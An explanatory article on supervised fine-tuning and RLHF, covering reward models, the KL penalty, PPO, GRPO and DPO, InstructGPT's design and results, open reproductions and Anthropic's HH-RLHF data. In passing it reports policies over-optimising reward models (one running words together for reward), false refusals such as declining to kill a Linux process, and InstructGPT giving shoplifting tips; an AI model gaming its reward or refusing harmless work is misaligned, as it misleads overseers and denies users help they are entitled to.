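# Supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF: the order of stages, the data and the size of the reward model

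## The three stages: imitation, reward model, reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model, which by default continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers first train the model to imitate example responses. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the first model by trial and error. OpenAI's InstructGPT gave the method its standard form in 2022, and most instruction-following models since have been trained with some version of it.

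Training starts from a pretrained or "base" model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives an example of how such a model responds. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. This further training, called post-training, changed how the model used a fact it already contained.

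### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model gives a probability to a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for a response of *T* tokens and π_θ for the model with parameters θ, that is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

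In SFT, developers take a prompt together with a response that a person or another model has written, and adjust θ to make that response more probable. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.07, and most of that comes from the least likely token.

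This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, which is called prompt masking. The model still learns how to use the prompt in its answer, but it isn't trained to predict what the user typed. An assistant doesn't need that skill, and when a long request has a one-line answer, most of an unmasked loss would come from the request. Developers also use a lower learning rate than in pretraining. The RLHF Book gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, whose peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The book puts the useful quantity of data at around a million prompts, after which returns diminish quickly.

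Each SFT training example contains one response, and training raises that response's probability. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in that response, so it does not measure whether a different response would have been better, worse or just as good. More data does not remove this limit. If the data contain a careful answer and a sloppy one to similar questions, the model learns to produce both. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that maximising likelihood also does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

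SFT also creates a mismatch between training and use. During SFT, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this distinction. It calls learning from supplied text "off-policy" and learning from the model's own fresh samples "on-policy", and classes SFT as the first and RLHF as the second. Off-policy training can introduce behaviour that the model would rarely produce unaided, while on-policy training corrects the model in the situations its own outputs lead to.

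Stiennon and colleagues found some early evidence that the difference matters. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the models' summaries with those written by the posters. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

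### The reward model

The remedy is to collect comparisons. Usually the SFT model generates two responses to one prompt and a labeller marks the better one, which produces a preference pair. People often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one, so the data can be cheaper as well as more informative.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

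$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, so a single score, such as 4.2, is meaningful only in comparison with another.

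The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small change. Developers take the SFT model, or a smaller relative of it, and add a layer that outputs a single number where the model would otherwise predict the next token. They then train it on preference pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the response the labeller preferred and *y_l* the other one. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. One pass over the data is the most common practice, since further passes tend to overfit.

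The reward model stage introduces two weaknesses that are never fully removed. First, the labels are noisy. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers with unusual care, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Second, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single score, although a response can easily be good on one count and bad on another.

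### The RLHF objective

In the last stage the model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left to run without restraint, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only accurate on text that resembles its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the policy, the reference model, which is usually the SFT model:

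$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single sampled response, the penalty is β times log(π_θ/π_ref), where the fraction is how many times more likely the response has become since the start of training.

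A small example shows what β does. Suppose response A scores 2.0, and the policy has become 20 times likelier than the reference model to write it. Response B scores 2.5, but the policy has become 20,000 times likelier to write it, which over 100 tokens requires a rise of only about 10% in the probability of each. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 3.0 and 9.9. With β at 0.1, the totals are 2.0 − 0.30 = 1.70 for A and 2.5 − 0.99 = 1.51 for B, so A has the higher total despite its lower score. With β at 0.02, the totals are 1.94 for A and 2.30 for B, so B's is higher.

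According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. It limits over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score continues to rise while the true quality of the responses falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning high scores from the reward model, even on new prompts, but it may do so by writing long, confident answers that are no more useful, or by repeating rare tokens that the reward model scores highly. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. It is regular enough that Gao, Schulman and Hilton could plot its course in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

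### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms account for most published work on this objective.

The early RLHF models used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). To measure whether a response was better or worse than expected, PPO trains another network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is called the "advantage". PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It limits the size of each update by clipping. With a limit of 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely as it was when the policy wrote the response, it no longer contributes to updates from that batch. PPO keeps four models in memory: policy, reference, reward and value. The value function is often as large as the policy and, unlike the reward and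 reference models, needs training throughout.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does away with the value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the reason: the value network, or critic, is typically the same size as the policy. GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt, and takes the group's average as the expected reward. The advantage of response *i* is

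$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of the response gets the same advantage. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. So do four responses with scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and this is a real drawback with a learned reward model, since a difference in score too small to mean anything gets the same push as a large one. Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation. GRPO keeps the clipping of PPO and, in its standard form, puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. It holds three models in memory: policy, reference and reward.

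Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the RLHF objective, namely that one can write down the policy that maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute *Z(x)* in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward, which gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs that contains no reward model. With ρ(y) for the ratio π_θ/π_ref, which says how many times likelier the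 policy is than the reference model to write *y*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50%. With β at 0.1, the implied preference reaches 73% when the policy has made the preferred response about 150 times more likely and the other about 150 times less likely. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model in memory, and the policy doesn't generate any text during training. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may become less similar to the policy's own outputs as training continues. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

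PPO and GRPO work with any source of reward, not just a learned model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. RLHF and RLVR can therefore use the same algorithm with different sources of reward. RLVR doesn't need a reward model in memory and avoids the errors of a learned scorer, though a policy can still exploit a badly written test. Lambert notes that many RLVR systems switch off the KL penalty. RLVR is limited to tasks where a program can check the result, which excludes judging whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

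### What varies from one pipeline to another

Developers who follow this outline still have four choices to make, and published pipelines differ a good deal in all of them.

The classic sequence is SFT, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning. Developers can also repeat this sequence, add RLVR before or after RLHF, or go back to SFT using the best responses from an earlier reinforcement learning run.

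The source of the data also varies. Either people or other models can write the example responses, and either can label the pairs. The prompts and the responses in the pairs can come from different sources too.

The size ratio is the reward model's parameter count divided by the policy's. In the 2020 summarisation work it was 1, and the value function was also the same size as the policy. The mathematics doesn't require equal sizes. A small reward model takes less compute to run on the many responses the policy generates in training, while a large one may be harder for the policy to exploit. If the policy is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the ratio also depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. DPO has no such ratio because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

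The last choice is a group of settings that trade helpfulness against harm: the share of safety prompts in the data, the instructions to labellers, the value of β, the number of reward models and the way of combining them. A bad balance can cause false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert reproduces an example from the chat models of 2023, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, a routine programming task, and the assistant declines to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Critics at the time blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks this criticism was misplaced, because the developers' data guidelines set the intended balance, training achieved that balance with some variance, and deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed. That seems right, though it leaves open how much of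 the variance comes from the reward model.

### RLHF in 2026

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into SFT, RLHF and RLVR, and describes how the standard recipe has changed. The recipe was the three-stage sequence in 2022 and 2023. By 2024 developers had added further stages and RLVR, and in 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became the main focus. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merge them by distillation. A single student model writes responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

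Compute has also shifted toward post-training. Lambert shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later figures are projections, and the estimate doesn't separate RLHF from other post-training.

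That share may well be modest. In June 2026, Lambert and the researcher Finbarr Timbers reviewed recent recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Judging by public information from laboratories, Lambert said, developers no longer use much human demonstration data for SFT, and reward models are still used but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert guessed that some human preference data is still used, with synthetic data playing a much bigger role. Timbers added that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes and that preferences now tend to enter through the reward in the reinforcement learning stage.

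Developers still need a learned judge for tasks where no program can check the answer. Lambert lists language-model graders among the big uses of reinforcement learning compute because developers rely on them heavily for such tasks. These graders do what the reward model did, whether or not they were trained on preference pairs.

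## InstructGPT: a 6B reward model for a 175B policy

InstructGPT is a family of three models, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, that OpenAI made by further training its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in enough detail for other groups to copy. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs of all three policies, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. OpenAI used a small reward model because large ones were unstable in training and took a lot of compute to run.

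### Labellers and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write the demonstrations and rank the responses. It screened them on how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts.

At first the labellers also had to write the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI trained an early model on the labellers' demonstrations, offered it on a web page where customers could try out models, and collected the prompts they typed. Most of the later prompts came from that page.

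| Stage | Training prompts from labellers | Training prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The SFT set had just under 13,000 prompts, compared with around a million in current practice, according to the RLHF Book. The prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because OpenAI built several training examples from the same instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. Over 96% of the data was in English. Among the customers' prompts, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% for classification or question answering.

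### Sixteen epochs of SFT

OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a reason to stop training, but the models' responses kept improving in both human ratings and reward-model score. Ouyang and colleagues therefore picked the final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, which predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

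The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain why the two measures diverged, but a likely reason is that the loss counts only the exact words of one labeller's response. A model that has seen its training examples 16 times gives very high probability to its own phrasing, so its loss is high whenever a held-out labeller phrased things differently. If the probability of a labeller's word drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the loss on that word rises from 2.30 to 3.91, even if the model's own word was just as good and a person reading the answer would not notice the difference.

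OpenAI used these 16-epoch models as baselines in its comparisons, but started reinforcement learning from separate SFT models, trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. These two-epoch models were also the reference for the KL penalty. The 10% mixture stood out among those OpenAI tried, though the final results were not very sensitive to the choice. The gap between the SFT baseline and InstructGPT therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a single checkpoint.

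### Turning rankings into pairs

A labeller who ranks *K* responses to a prompt produces K(K−1)/2 preference pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, minus any ties, which OpenAI dropped. Ranking produces many comparisons with little labelling effort, but the pairs overlap because each response appears in up to K−1 of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

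The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses. The reward model then scores each response once and reuses that score in every comparison, so 36 pairs require only nine forward passes. The model's accuracy on held-out data also improved considerably.

Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. A better reward model than OpenAI's could have scored higher than the rate at which labellers agreed. If every comparison were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would also score about 84%.

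### Why the reward model had 6 billion parameters

Ouyang and colleagues tried 175B reward models, which could reach a lower validation loss. They decided against them because training at that size was less stable, which made the models a poor starting point for PPO's value function, and because using a reward model and value function that large would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies, though the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

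Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes. The reward model was about 4.6 times the size of the 1.3B policy, the same size as the 6B policy and 0.034 times the size of the 175B policy. NVIDIA later deliberately used reward models larger than the policies for Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron 3.

The value function and the reward model both take text and output one number, so OpenAI copied the trained reward model's weights into the value function before PPO began. The value function therefore had to be the same size as the reward model.

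The effect on memory is large. For the biggest InstructGPT model, PPO's policy, reference, reward and value models came to

$$175 + 175 + 6 + 6 = 362 \text{ billion parameters}$$

Four models of 175 billion parameters each would have had 700 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, they would have taken up 1,400 GB. The models InstructGPT used took up 724 GB, which is 48% less.

The count of parameters hides where the saving comes from. The frozen reference and reward models need only their weights, at two bytes per parameter, but the policy and value function are in training and need much more. OpenAI kept a second, 32-bit copy of the weights and used the Adam optimiser, which stores two further numbers for each parameter. Assuming 16-bit gradients and 32-bit optimiser values, a parameter in training takes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes. The totals are then

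$$16 \times (175 + 6) + 2 \times (175 + 6) = 3{,}258 \text{ GB}$$

$$16 \times (175 + 175) + 2 \times (175 + 175) = 6{,}300 \text{ GB}$$

before counting activations or the running average of the policy's weights that OpenAI also kept. The saving is 3,042 GB, and 2,704 GB of it, or 89%, comes from the value function.

So the main benefit of a small reward model was the small value function that came with it. The argument for a small reward model is much weaker for GRPO, which has no value function. By the same arithmetic, shrinking the reward model from 175 to 6 billion parameters under GRPO would save 338 of 3,500 GB, or about 10%.

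### PPO-ptx and the alignment tax

In the last stage, the policy wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, with β at 0.02. Labellers liked the resulting model, but it scored lower than before on several standard tests of language ability. Losing other abilities through training for helpfulness or safety is called an alignment tax.

OpenAI's remedy was to keep pretraining the model while it did reinforcement learning. The variant, called PPO-ptx, adds one term to the usual RLHF objective:

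$$+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

At each step, the trainer computes a gradient from PPO and another from next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ and adds the two. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the models trained this way, called PPO-ptx.

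The results for the 175B models, with a few worked examples in each prompt, were as follows.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

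Without worked examples the recovery was less complete. On SQuADv2, GPT-3 scored 64.3, the PPO model 43.7 and the PPO-ptx model 59.9.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy close to where it started, could restore the lost scores on its own. They used the 1.3B model with γ at zero and GPT-3 as the reference. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, SQuADv2 and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A γ of 20 or more restored both scores with a modest drop in reward, and human ratings hardly changed. A likely explanation is that the KL penalty only measures drift on the policy's responses to customers' prompts. It does not directly penalize forgetting how to translate French, for example, whereas the pretraining text covers a wide range of material.

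The KL penalty was still needed for its original purpose. With the pretraining mix in place, human ratings were best when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. Even with the mix, longer training could lower benchmark scores. The 1.3B model's SQuADv2 and DROP scores fell slightly below GPT-3's when OpenAI doubled the number of responses. Ouyang and colleagues add that pretraining text can reinforce bad behaviour that it contains.

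### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT model 85 ± 3% of the time over GPT-3, and 71 ± 4% of the time over GPT-3 with carefully chosen worked examples in its prompt. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

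OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The choice of prompts mattered more here than their number, because the public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of task.

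Fine-tuning took far less compute than pretraining. The 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train and the PPO-ptx model took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit arose partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to favour hedged answers.

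### Truthfulness, toxicity and harmful requests

On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human graders found small but significant improvements, except that the 1.3B model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. An automatic grader rated 69% of the 175B model's answers both true and informative, up from 25% for GPT-3. According to the paper's acknowledgements, however, two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains.

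OpenAI had the models complete sentences from the web and automatically scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. When told to be respectful, the 175B InstructGPT model averaged 0.196 and GPT-3 averaged 0.233. With no instruction, they were about level, at 0.234 and 0.231. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT averaged 0.400 and GPT-3 averaged 0.285. Training had made the model follow instructions more closely, and whether that reduced toxicity depended on the instruction. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

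InstructGPT also followed harmful requests. In one example, when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical suggestions.

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, then reversed that priority for the final evaluation. The reward model had therefore learned a different standard from the one OpenAI used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues knew this and left refusals for later work. They argued that which requests a model should refuse depends on the application, and that a model trained to refuse might also decline innocuous requests.

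### Reproductions

Microsoft's open-source version of the pipeline used an even smaller reward model relative to the policy. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) paired a 350-million-parameter reward model with policies of 13 and 66 billion parameters, ratios of 0.027 and 0.005. For the 13B policy, training the reward model took 15 minutes of a 13.6-hour run, and reinforcement learning took 10.8 hours. The paper reports speed, cost and a sample conversation, so it shows that the pipeline runs with models of such different sizes, but it doesn't establish how good the reward model is. Yao and colleagues also noted that other groups often left out OpenAI's weight averaging and pretraining mix.

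*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of dialogue policies from 160 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained with the same 6B reward model. The reward model was therefore between 37.5 and 0.3 times the size of the policy. At every size, human judges preferred the PPO model to an SFT model of the same size at least 60% of the time. This fits OpenAI's experience that a single reward model can work for many policies, though the experiment didn't test whether a larger one would have worked better for the 20B policy. PPO needed large batches and a low learning rate, and the policy over-optimised the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak.

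Havrilla and colleagues also tried skipping SFT, which worked only for the two largest policies. The results led them to a different view of the alignment tax, that it comes mainly from SFT. At 6.9 billion parameters, SFT cut accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA from 15.1% to 2.7%, and PPO afterwards left it at 3.0%. PPO applied directly to the base model left accuracy at 14.9%.

OpenAI's figures support that only for small models. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, the 1.3B model's score fell from 58.9 to 46.6 after SFT and was 48.1 after PPO, but for the 175B model most of the loss appeared after PPO. The *trlX* experiments also updated only eight layers during PPO and used a much lower learning rate than in SFT, which limited the damage PPO could do. It seems safer to say that either stage can cause the tax.

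Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with a reward model as large as the policy each time. The reward models' accuracy rose with size, from 63% to 67% to 69%. The judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time. At 1 billion parameters, two of the four runs over-optimised. They got more reward than the others by running words together without spaces, and the judge preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. The 1B reward model probably contributed to this, since it agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time. But the policy was small too, and because the two models were always the same size, their effects can't be separated.

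Many of their implementation details concern the token that marks the end of a text. Programmers often reuse it to pad short examples to a fixed length and then exclude padding from the loss. This also excludes the real end-of-text token, so the model never learns to stop. The reward model depends on this token too, because training corrects its score only there. Scores at earlier tokens have no meaning, and Huang and colleagues found them to be almost always negative. They gave any response that lacked the end-of-text token a fixed reward of −1.

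### When the value function's head start fails

Those meaningless early scores matter for OpenAI's practice of copying the reward model into the value function. Huang and colleagues did the same and recommended it. But Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that copying the reward model this way makes PPO fail on mathematics problems where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

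A value model should predict the reward still to come, but one copied from the reward model gives low values to early tokens, because the text is still incomplete, and higher values to later ones. PPO therefore credits the last token for each rise in value. These false gains add up along the response, and early tokens get the most credit. The policy learns to favour early tokens over late ones, its responses get shorter, and it stops reasoning at length.

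Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, first trained the value function on responses from a fixed SFT model until its predictions were accurate. PPO usually shrinks the final reward by 5% for each token it passes back through, so a token 100 places from the end receives 0.6% of it. The team also removed this shrinkage for the value function but kept it for the policy. Together the changes raised the score on AIME, a competition mathematics test, from 5.6 to 49.0, and both were necessary.

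*VAPO* (2025) adopted the same two changes. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which trains a model to write fast GPU code over many steps, also trains its value function in advance. Without that step, the value function learned nothing useful and training eventually collapsed.

OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value function from the reward model, which worked for responses of at most about a thousand tokens. For long reasoning, the value function needs its own training, and GRPO doesn't use one. In either case, the reward model no longer has to be a good starting point for the value function, which was one of OpenAI's two reasons for limiting it to 6 billion parameters.

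## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained one assistant to be both helpful and harmless. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to be helpful and left refusals for later work. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, mixed them, and trained a single reward model (which its papers call a preference model) on the mixture. The largest policy and the largest reward model each had 52 billion parameters. The two kinds of data were hard to balance, and many early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

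### A distilled prompt in place of demonstrations

Anthropic used a single prompt of about 4,600 words instead of collecting human-written responses for SFT. Two researchers wrote the prompt, which consists of 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. A pretrained model given this prompt continues in the same style. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that the prompt also made models avoid harmful behaviour more often, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

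A prompt of this length takes up context and compute on every request. Fine-tuning on its text would avoid that, but has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64. The fine-tuned model does quickly pick up the pattern once a text starts counting.

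Their solution was context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it. With *C* for the prompt, *X* for ordinary text and *p*₀ for the original model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

For the 2022 assistant, Anthropic put the prompt in front of many passages of text, half from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At each position, it recorded the 52B model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. It then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt. These distilled models were the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the KL penalty.

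### Pretraining the reward model

The reward model also had an extra training stage. Before using the crowdworkers' choices, Anthropic trained it on millions of pairs from public sources: Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages where an editor had reverted suspected vandalism.

Some of the researchers were surprised that these pairs worked best when converted to good/bad labels. If text A was better than text B, the team replaced that pair with two new ones, one in which A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad", and one in which B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from the target task, models pretrained this way were about 5% more accurate on average than models pretrained on the original rankings, and after 5,000 pairs the advantage was about 2%. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on rankings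 has to unlearn part of them when the new task ranks texts differently, whereas the good/bad labels teach it to recognise quality without fixing an order. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra pretraining stage helped models above about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones.

### The HH-RLHF dataset

Crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork held conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn they picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they did "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its failures) and picked the more *harmful* response. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

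*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-teaming work, in which 324 workers made 38,961 attacks. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. Workers saw two responses at a time, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure, and each choice between the two also produced a labelled pair for the reward model.

The comparisons came in three batches, according to the model that wrote the responses.

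| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Context-distilled model with rejection sampling, usually from 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

About 73% of the comparisons therefore concern helpfulness. Anthropic published the data as HH-RLHF, which other groups have since used to train hundreds of models. The developers of Rufus-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, were still reusing the dataset's prompts in 2026.

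Anthropic's labels were noisier than OpenAI's. Anthropic vetted its workers on how well they wrote, without checking their choices between responses, and its researchers later agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Workers rarely checked facts and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on a test that Anthropic wrote, it scored a polished but misleading answer above one in which the assistant admitted ignorance.

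### Accuracy by size and quantity of data

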